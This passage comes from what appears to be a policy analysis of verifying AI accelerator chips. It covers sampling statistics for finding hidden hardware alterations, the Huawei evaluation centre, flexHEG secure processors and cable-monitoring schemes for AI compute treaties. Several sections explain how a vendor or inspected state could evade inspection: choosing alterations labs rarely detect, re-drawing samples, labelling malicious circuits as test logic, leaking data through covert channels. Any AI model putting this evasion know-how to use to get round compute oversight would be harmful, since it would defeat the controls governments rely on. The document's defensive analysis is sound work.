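|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 4.9% altered | 60 | $1.8M | $18–144M |
| More than 0.1% altered | about 3,000 | $90M | $0.9–7.2 billion |
| Even one altered chip in 100,000 | 95,000 | $2.9 billion | $29–228 billion |

Later examinations of the same design should cost less than the first, but the last column covers only changes in or around one block. Reconstructing sixty whole dies at $10 million to $128 million each would cost between $0.6 billion and $7.7 billion. A rich state could afford that if it cared enough, but destroying 95,000 chips to protect the remaining 5,000 would make no sense, whatever the cost.

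### When the laboratory misses some

In practice s is below 1. On the newest chip in the Bochum experiment, the team's software found three of the six changes to working cells, so take s = 0.5. Solving the formula for the 0.1 per cent case gives:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 6,000

Halving the detection rate doubles the number of chips the inspector must examine, which brings the cost of the chips alone to $180 million. If the inspector still stops after sixty clean chips, up to 9.7 per cent of the fleet could be altered, rather than 4.9 per cent.

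If only one chip in the fleet has been altered, a larger sample can't raise the chance of finding it above the detection rate. At a detection rate of 92.5 per cent, an inspector who destroyed every chip to examine it would still have only a 92.5 per cent chance of finding the alteration.

A fleet sample also tends to lower s, because the laboratory can't fill in a damaged patch on one chip using another chip, which may not have the alteration.

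The inspector needs a figure for s to use any of this. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) considers two inspectors who independently examine the same items and both miss some defects. The overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the number of defects and each inspector's detection rate. Suppose two laboratories check the same chip against a reference file with secretly planted changes. The first finds 30, the second finds 24, and 20 appear on both lists. The first laboratory found 20 of the second's 24, so its detection rate is about 83 per cent. The second found 20 of the first's 30, or 67 per cent. The estimated total is 30 ÷ 0.83, or 36. Together the laboratories found 34, so an estimated two changes were missed by both. The method works only if the two laboratories miss changes for different reasons. If both use the same kind of image,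 they will tend to miss the same changes, and their estimated detection rates will be too high.

The formula also does not account for false positives. If reviewers wrongly judged one in every thousand clean chips to be altered, a sample of 3,000 clean chips would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. An inspector planning a large sample would therefore need a second laboratory to confirm any finding before a government acted on it. Because the first examination destroys the chip, the second laboratory would have only images and fragments to work from.

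### Who picks the chips

All these numbers depend on random selection. An inspector who takes sixty chips from one pallet may have learned about one shipment sixty times.

An inspector can sometimes do better than a random sample by picking chips from every production run. Suppose a fleet came from fifty runs of equal size and the factory altered every chip in one run. Sixty random picks would include an altered chip about 70 per cent of the time. Picking one chip from each run would always include one and would require only fifty chips, provided the records of which chip came from which run have not been falsified.

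The party under inspection shouldn't be able to choose the sample or ask for another one. In the protocol that Karamuk and colleagues propose for datasets, the owner first registers a fixed list of items with several independent servers. An unpredictable random number then determines which items the owner has to reveal. A treaty could do the same with a list of chip identifiers. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100, a single draw misses all ten 35 per cent of the time. If the owner can secretly make five draws and show only the best, the chance of escaping detection rises to 88 per cent. A state that could call off an unfavourable inspection by claiming maintenance, then wait for a new draw, would have a similar advantage.

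*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), which deals with security searches, adds that the inspector should not exclude any item that could be the bad one. The rule is sensible but would be hard to apply to AI chips, because a military is unlikely to let foreign inspectors destroy, or even locate, its accelerators. If a tenth of the fleet were exempt, the bound would apply only to the other nine tenths.

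A clean result also cannot be generalised to chips missing from the list. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how an earlier system of international nuclear inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while under inspection.

### From a detection rate to a probability

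A government deciding whether to buy a chip may care less about a confidence bound than about the probability that the chip contains something unwanted. To calculate that probability, it needs a prior, which is an estimate made before the examination.

Take an alteration that would be in every chip, and suppose the government gives it a 1 per cent chance. Imagine 10,000 chip designs about which it has the same suspicion. On average 100 have the alteration and 9,900 do not. At a detection rate of 92.5 per cent, which is the 37 out of 40 from Bochum, the laboratory misses 7.5 of the 100. It also passes all 9,900 clean designs, if reviewers resolve every false alarm correctly. The probability that a design with a clean result is altered is therefore:

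7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 9,900) ≈ 0.08 per cent

This is a large improvement for one examination, but it is sensitive to both inputs. The table repeats the calculation for a second, more suspicious government and for other detection rates. Forty changes are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and 80 per cent is near the bottom of the plausible range.

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result, prior 1% | Probability after a clean result, prior 20% |
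|---|---:|---:|
| 92.5% | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0% | 1% | 20% |

The two governments could accept the same images, detection rate and clean result, yet their estimates of the remaining risk could still differ by a factor of more than twenty. Both would have good reason to feel safer than before, but the more suspicious one might still refuse to buy the chips.

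The bottom row applies to any alteration that the method can't detect. For example, if the laboratory images only the cells, it will get a clean result whether or not the wiring above them has been altered. The probability therefore stays at 1 per cent, however carefully the laboratory works.

A government usually doesn't know which kind of alteration it faces. Suppose it splits its 1 per cent probability of an alteration evenly between kinds the laboratory detects 92.5 per cent of the time and kinds it can't detect at all. A clean result then lowers the total only to about 0.54 per cent. Nearly all of what remains comes from the undetectable kinds, so the government would gain more from a different kind of test than from a better version of the same one.

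The value of examining a second specimen depends on why the laboratory misses alterations. If dust and scratches cause the misses, a second clean specimen lowers the probability of an undetected alteration from 0.08 to about 0.006 per cent. If the altered cell looks like the original in that kind of image, the laboratory will miss it again in the second specimen.

### An opponent who knows the method

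The 92.5 per cent detection rate is an average over forty changes that Thorben Moos made for a test, presumably without knowing which ones his colleagues' software would miss. A real opponent could read the published results and choose the kind of change that laboratories find least often. The relevant rate is then the lowest for any usable kind of change, not the average. Suppose a method finds 99 per cent of nine kinds of alteration and none of a tenth. It would average about 89 per cent in a test with equal numbers of each kind, but would find nothing if an opponent knew to use only the tenth.

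An opponent can hide a modification where inspectors aren't looking, whereas a defect in ordinary quality control, such as a crack in a weld, doesn't move in response to inspection. Publishing a detection rate can therefore make it out of date, but nobody else can check the rate unless it is published. For verification in general, Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which outsiders vet some of the details and others stay confidential, so that an opponent has to worry about both.

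An agency could publish its imaging method but keep some of the comparisons it runs on the images secret, or choose at random which specimens get an additional electrical test. It could also ask people outside the laboratory to plant changes in the reference file that they think would be hardest to detect. The lowest detection rate for these changes would be a better input for the formula than an average over changes that were easy to find. But secrecy suits an importing state better than a treaty body, because the other party to a treaty would have to accept a result from a test it couldn't examine.

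### Why a perfect match would not be enough

Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. A laboratory has to take both chips apart to compare them completely, so it can show only that two now-destroyed chips matched. Measurements that leave the chips intact are too coarse to reveal a small alteration, and even unaltered chips differ from one another.

Even a weak measurement could make sampling more efficient if it were applied to every chip. Suppose one chip in a fleet of 100,000 has been altered, and a scan has a 50 per cent chance of ranking it among the 1,000 most unusual. If the laboratory missed nothing, delayering those 1,000 chips would find the altered one half the time, while delayering 1,000 chips chosen at random would find it 1 per cent of the time. No published measurement has done this for a small alteration in a chip as large as an accelerator,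 but the possible gain is large enough to justify more research.

A clean result can also go out of date, because somebody could tamper with a chip the day after the inspectors leave. Seals and cameras can help, and Harack and colleagues expect that most ways of making tampering evident would not compromise the inspected state's security. International nuclear inspectors already work this way, and Baker reports that they checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. A seal can keep a sample's result valid, but it can't reveal an alteration made before the inspectors applied it.

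Some properties of a circuit don't appear in images of its shape. Two transistors with the same outline can behave differently, because their behaviour depends partly on impurities that the factory adds to the silicon. A netlist describes a circuit as 0s and 1s, so it can omit a component whose effect depends on voltages in between. Baker and colleagues say that an inspector who matches a netlist to a layout should also check for such analog additions, and they cite earlier work suggesting that delayering only part of a chip may reveal them. That is encouraging, but a specialist has to look in the right place, and comparing shapes alone gives no reason to look there.

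A clean result for firmware needs a date and a version number, because the vendor can update the firmware after the examination. Asking the chip to report its own firmware is a weak check because, as Baker and colleagues point out, malicious firmware might hide its own properties. They suggest delayering and scanning the memory that holds the first piece of startup code. The inspector would also need evidence that the chip keeps running the approved firmware between visits.

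The hardest case may be a circuit that the inspector understands perfectly but the vendor later misuses. A laboratory could correctly describe the chip's reset circuit as ordinary, and the vendor might still plan to shut down a customer's machines with it. No image of the chip could reveal this, because the misuse depends on the vendor's intentions and on instructions it may send later, so s in the formula is zero. To reduce this risk, a customer would have to restrict who can send the chip instructions.

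### What random inspection can deter

This may ask too much of inspectors. An inspection that would probably miss a single altered chip could still deter a government or company from altering any. Tax authorities don't audit every return, but people mostly pay because they might be audited.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) bases its proposal for monitoring AI training on this idea. It assumes a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips large enough to make detection likely. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

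Deterrence may need much less than 95 per cent. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody notices and loses L if it is caught, and P is the chance of being caught. The violation has a negative expected value when:

P > G ÷ (G + L)

If a violator would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping detection, a 10 per cent chance of detection is the break-even point. If inspections were held every three months and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching a continuing violation, the chance of catching it within three years would be about 72 per cent.

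Random inspection works best when a violation needs many altered chips. Secretly training a large AI model, for example, may require altering the monitoring circuits of thousands of accelerators. The table shows roughly how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a fleet of 100,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Altered chips the violation needs | Laboratory finds every alteration | Finds half | Finds one in ten |
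|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | not possible | not possible |

In the top row, where a tenth of the fleet has been altered, even a poor laboratory is good enough. Inspectors who detect only one in ten of the altered chips they examine would probably catch the state by examining about 300 chips. Perfect inspectors would need only about thirty, at a cost of less than $1 million in hardware. This is a strong case for inspection, and it doesn't depend on proving that two chips are identical.

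The number of chips to inspect remains manageable for a global fleet. Baker assumed that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and deliberately set the worldwide total very high, at 2.5 billion. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. With the estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the same calculation gives about 460 to 4,650. Destroying that many chips would cost between $14 million and $140 million in hardware, though Baker's inspectors would not necessarily destroy them.

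Baker also offers some historical support. The strongest system for each of the three types of nuclear treaty he studied had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though that record would not include undetected ones. A missile is also much easier to recognise than a few altered gates, so nuclear inspectors had a higher s than chip inspectors are likely to have.

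Deterrence is much weaker when a violator needs to modify only one chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a modified chip that lets an outsider into a protected group of chips, with access to large amounts of unencrypted data. They consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting finished chips. If inspectors took sixty chips at random from a fleet of 100,000, they would have a 0.06 per cent chance of picking the modified one. For the violator to be worse off on average, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 1,600 times the gain from the violation.

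A vendor that puts an unwanted function into every chip can't recall all the evidence, because the chips belong to thousands of customers in many countries. Any customer could give a chip to a laboratory years later, when microscopes and software may be better. If ten laboratories each had only a 20 per cent chance of finding the function, and missed it for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 89 per cent. They would need to use different methods, because if all ten relied on the same kind of image, they would all miss an alteration that it can't show.

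## What changes when the vendor cooperates or the chip is built for inspection

When an inspection finds nothing wrong, the remaining doubt comes partly from the vendor's secrecy and partly from the chip itself. Britain's experience with Huawei helps separate the two, because Huawei let specialists with British security clearance read its code.

### Ten years inside Huawei's software

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and internet network equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and supplied it with source code, the text programmers write before software turns it into machine instructions. The staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency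 GCHQ, approved their programme of work.

An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre every year from 2014. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) covers the centre's work in 2019. That year its staff of about 39 completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of network deployments, including early 5G equipment. They aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

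The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. For 2014–15, it concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*). By 2017–18, it could give "only limited assurance" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*). It repeated that judgement for 2019 and blamed serious and systematic defects in how Huawei wrote and secured its software. It credited Huawei with fixing many specific faults during 2020 but saw "no overall improvement" in quality (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*).

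None of these findings was a backdoor. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the law firm Skadden, notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But the centre could not confirm that Huawei's products were secure, because poor code contains accidental weaknesses that an attacker from any country could use, and a deliberate weakness among them would be hard to recognise.

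The centre also had trouble showing that it was reading the right code. British networks run binaries, the machine instructions compiled from source code, and Commsrisk reported a concern that these might differ from the software the centre had examined. The NCSC wanted Huawei to adopt repeatable builds, in which the same source code always produces the same binary, so that the centre could build its own copy and compare it with the installed one. In 2019 the centre wrote five reports on the problem, and in 2020 Huawei was still working on it. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says that Huawei also had too little control over security-critical software from other companies.

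The board's complaints were mainly about telecom software, which changes with every release, while the circuit on an accelerator die stays the same, so they are no evidence about hidden circuits in chips. The matching problem is still a useful comparison, because matching is easier for software. An inspector can compare two binaries byte by byte, on any number of machines, without damaging anything, but has to take a chip apart to match it to its design. A cooperative vendor and a well-staffed centre struggled for years to match software, so a regulator shouldn't expect matching chips to go smoothly just because the vendor is willing.

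Cooperation also leaves the inspector dependent on the vendor. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre analysed, and the board objected. That year the government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, largely because American sanctions had disrupted the company's supply of chips. Years of evaluations gave no assurance about products built from different parts. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report on the centre since 2021.

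### A layout file from the vendor

For an accelerator, the nearest equivalent to Huawei's source code would be the layout file and the hardware code it was produced from, which describes the circuit in named modules. Design software can extract an exact netlist from a layout file, and chip designers routinely do this to check their work before manufacture. An inspector with the file would not need to recover 20 billion gates from microscope images or work out which of 80,000 oddities were recovery errors.

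The laboratory would still have to image a chip to check that it matches the file, as the Bochum team did. At that team's false-alarm rate, reviewing the flagged cells on an H100 would cost roughly $1.5 million to $9.3 million in wages, and the review would not cover the wiring above them. Without a file, correcting the images would cost $5.8 million to $69.4 million.

| Difficulty for an outside inspector | With the layout file and hardware code |
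|---|---|
| Errors in the recovered netlist | Gone, since software extracts the netlist from the file |
| Gates and wires without names | Mostly gone, since the code has names and modules |
| No reference for the images | Gone |
| A hidden function in the vendor's design | Easier to search for, but no proof of absence |
| The loss of every chip examined | No change |
| Possible differences between chips | No change |
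| New firmware after the sale | No change |

A vendor under suspicion could hand over a file that leaves out the unwanted function, but a laboratory might notice that the file differs from the chip. It would be safer for the vendor to leave the function in and label it as something ordinary, such as a test circuit. The chip, the file and the hardware code would then all agree, and the inspector would still have to work out what the circuit was really for. The file makes that search much easier, and most of the remaining difficulty comes from the size of the design.

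The vendor would have to reveal its most valuable secret. A complete layout file contains Nvidia's circuit design, including where the chip stores its keys. It also contains TSMC's standard cells and dimensions, and often blocks that other companies have licensed to Nvidia in confidence. All of these companies would have to agree to share it. Governments would probably have a say too, since American export rules restrict the technology for advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues expect the home states of such companies to treat the loss of these secrets as an economic and even a military risk.

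The vendor could reduce the exposure by revealing the file in pieces. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic commitments, in which someone publishes a short digest of private data and can later prove that the data have not changed. A vendor could divide the H100's layout into 10,000 tiles, each about 0.29 millimetres wide, and publish a digest of each. It would then reveal only 100 tiles, which the inspector would pick at random. The inspector would almost certainly pick an altered tile if the factory had altered a tenth of them, but would have only a 1 per cent chance if it had altered just one. This helps against a dishonest factory but hardly at all against a dishonest vendor, because nobody could work out what the whole circuit does from scattered tiles.

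### Watching the chip being made

Harack and colleagues conclude that advanced chips are difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively. Inspectors who watch the design and manufacture could check each mask against an agreed layout file, so they would not have to rely only on destroying finished chips. Checking a mask is easier than checking a die because the pattern on a mask is usually four times as large as the one it prints. One set of checked masks would cover every chip made from it.

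Inspectors would also have to make sure that the factory used only those masks and that nobody altered the wafers during their roughly three months in production. That would require putting inspectors or their sensors inside a plant full of TSMC's secrets. Harack and colleagues say that no method exists for watching production this closely without revealing those secrets. As an encouraging precedent, they cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which relied on equipment that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility complied. Work on such equipment began years before the two sides signed.

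The alternative is to make chips simple enough to inspect afterwards, with fewer layers and larger features. Harack and colleagues warn that such chips might perform worse, especially accelerators and the network chips that link them, since these have gained most from newer processes. As a rough comparison, Nvidia's GM200, a large 28 nm GPU from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would need about 6,000 square millimetres, or more than seven dies of the H100's size. Even 28 nm may be too fine, because the Bochum team missed half of the changed working cells on the 28 nm chip.

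It is hard to build an accelerator that is both competitive and fully inspectable. To avoid this problem, several proposals leave the accelerator untrusted and have the inspector trust something much simpler instead.

### A second processor beside the accelerator

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a design called flexHEG, which places each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate secure processor. All data going to or from the accelerator would pass through the secure processor, which could block or encrypt it. The processor could, for example, stop a training run that exceeded an agreed size.

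The secure processor's design would be open source, so anyone could study it, and several authorised parties would have to sign each firmware update. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, perhaps by blowing microscopic fuses.

Inspectors would still need to confirm that each batch of secure processors matched the published design and that the enclosures were sound. Petrie and colleagues think that random inspections and other monitoring of the supply chain could be enough. Inspectors would be in a much better position than with an H100 and no design file, because they would have a complete public reference and no vendor would have a secret to protect in that part of the machine.

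The strongest objection is that a secure processor made with an old, easily imaged process may be too slow. It has to handle all the data that passes between accelerators, which can reach 900 gigabytes a second for one H100. Ansari calls the loss of performance an open engineering question that the published work has not addressed. A fast enough processor might need a process that inspectors can't image reliably, in which case flexHEG would move the original problem to a smaller chip rather than remove it. That would still be worthwhile, but it would fall short of the proposal's goal.

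Ansari also objects that the design has a single point of failure, since an attacker who defeats the secure processor defeats the whole device. A separate proposal by Petrie avoids this by spreading up to 10,000 copies of a licence-checking block across the accelerator. But the inspector is then back to checking circuits inside the accelerator's own die.

An importing state might like flexHEG less than a treaty body would. The secure processor could block a shutdown command from outside, but not a shutdown function running on a timer inside the accelerator. The design also adds its own shutdown function. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device could stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so. To protect owners, they would let every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Whether a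 government would accept that probably depends on who holds the signing keys.

The technology is immature. Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2024 that some version was feasible, but unsure how secure it could be. They mentioned a demonstration unit being developed from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, which wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari described this kind of metering hardware as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari also cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all.

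### Watching the cables instead

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, Cankaya rejects the idea of relying on mutually trusted chips. Cankaya thinks rival states should distrust any processor they didn't make themselves, even after inspecting it. The draft cites, among its reasons, research on alterations that change only the impurities in the silicon and are nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope.

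The system would monitor data centres that already exist:

1. A device on the fibre-optic cable copies the data going into and out of a group of accelerators. It sends the inspecting state only hashes, which are short digests of the data.
2. The inspected state keeps the data, and calculates the same hashes to make sure the device is sending nothing else.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state has to enter the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
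4. Those computers rerun the work and check that it gives the recorded result and follows the agreed rules. At least three sets of them, trusted by the two states and a third party, must agree before any verdict leaves the room.

Each side relies on its own computers and can check the other's output, so nobody needs to delayer an accelerator. Both sides do have to inspect the parts that control where the data go, which are simple optical components. One kind of splitter, for instance, is made of glass fibres fused together, and a laboratory can check it under a microscope. Inspectors would also need to check the cabling, control who enters the building, and watch for radio signals or sound that could carry data without using the monitored cable.

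Rerunning a sample of the work a chip has done relies on the same statistics as sampling chips, but costs far less. A sample of 3,000 means rerunning 3,000 pieces of work instead of destroying $90 million worth of accelerators. Sampling chips is expensive because the regulator has to look inside them, so a regulator who only needs to know what the chips did can avoid that expense.

Hidden communication is probably the most serious weakness. Cankaya doesn't expect to block every radio signal or fluctuation in the power line, and aims to keep such leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry more than ten million characters of text a day, enough for the answers from a secretly operated model. Regulators would need a much lower limit to prevent that, or other evidence to detect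 undeclared work on the accelerators. Filling all the spare memory with random data and then testing whether it is still there could help, because it would leave no memory free for hidden work.

An honest state could also fail a check. Accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order, so rerunning the same work can give slightly different results unless someone has recorded enough detail about the original run. Cankaya believes this is solvable and has demonstrated exact reruns for one small language model. A hardware fault could also cause a mismatch, so the two states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

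Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya hopes to add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use devices that copy network traffic, which supports that hope, but some other parts don't exist in the required form, including a hardwired filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic. The target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Even a finished system would be more useful for verifying a treaty than for protecting a state that imports chips, because it checks what the owner did with the chips and not what the vendor put in them.

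### Processors old enough to trust

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Radiation measurements can help confirm that an object is a real warhead, but they can also reveal how it works, so the inspecting side should see only a yes or a no. The owner worries that the measuring device will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to give a yes every time.

Cankaya describes two attempts at such a device. CIVET runs jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, while TRIS uses custom hardware for one specific comparison. Cankaya judges that three decades of research have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple custom chips.

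Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, who worked together at Princeton University, proposed using a processor from the 1970s instead. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 chip used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. Its features are several micrometres wide, so they are visible under an ordinary optical microscope, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. Its age also helps, because nobody in 1975 had a reason to hide a function in a home-computer chip in case it was later used to inspect a warhead.

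Inspectors would still have to check that the chips in the device were genuine, since a state could put a modern imitation in an old package. They could buy a large batch second-hand and take apart a random sample. They would also have to check the memory, the radiation detector's electronics and the program. The prototype shows the idea can work in a laboratory, but no treaty has adopted it.

The 6502 is far too slow for AI. It runs at about one million clock cycles a second, and a 400-gigabit-per-second network cable carries about 50,000 bytes in each cycle, so the chip could not hash that traffic, let alone run a model.

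A 6502 might still be able to check the inspected state's claims. In part of Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives a task to a fast, untrusted accelerator without revealing what answer the state claimed. The accelerator can't copy the claim, so it has to do the task, and the small computer only compares the two answers. A 6502 could compare two 32-byte hashes in about a thousandth of a second. TrustGuard, a research design, divides the work similarly, and its checking circuit takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code to describe. A much faster machine would still have to produce the hashes, and each side would want to build that machine itself.
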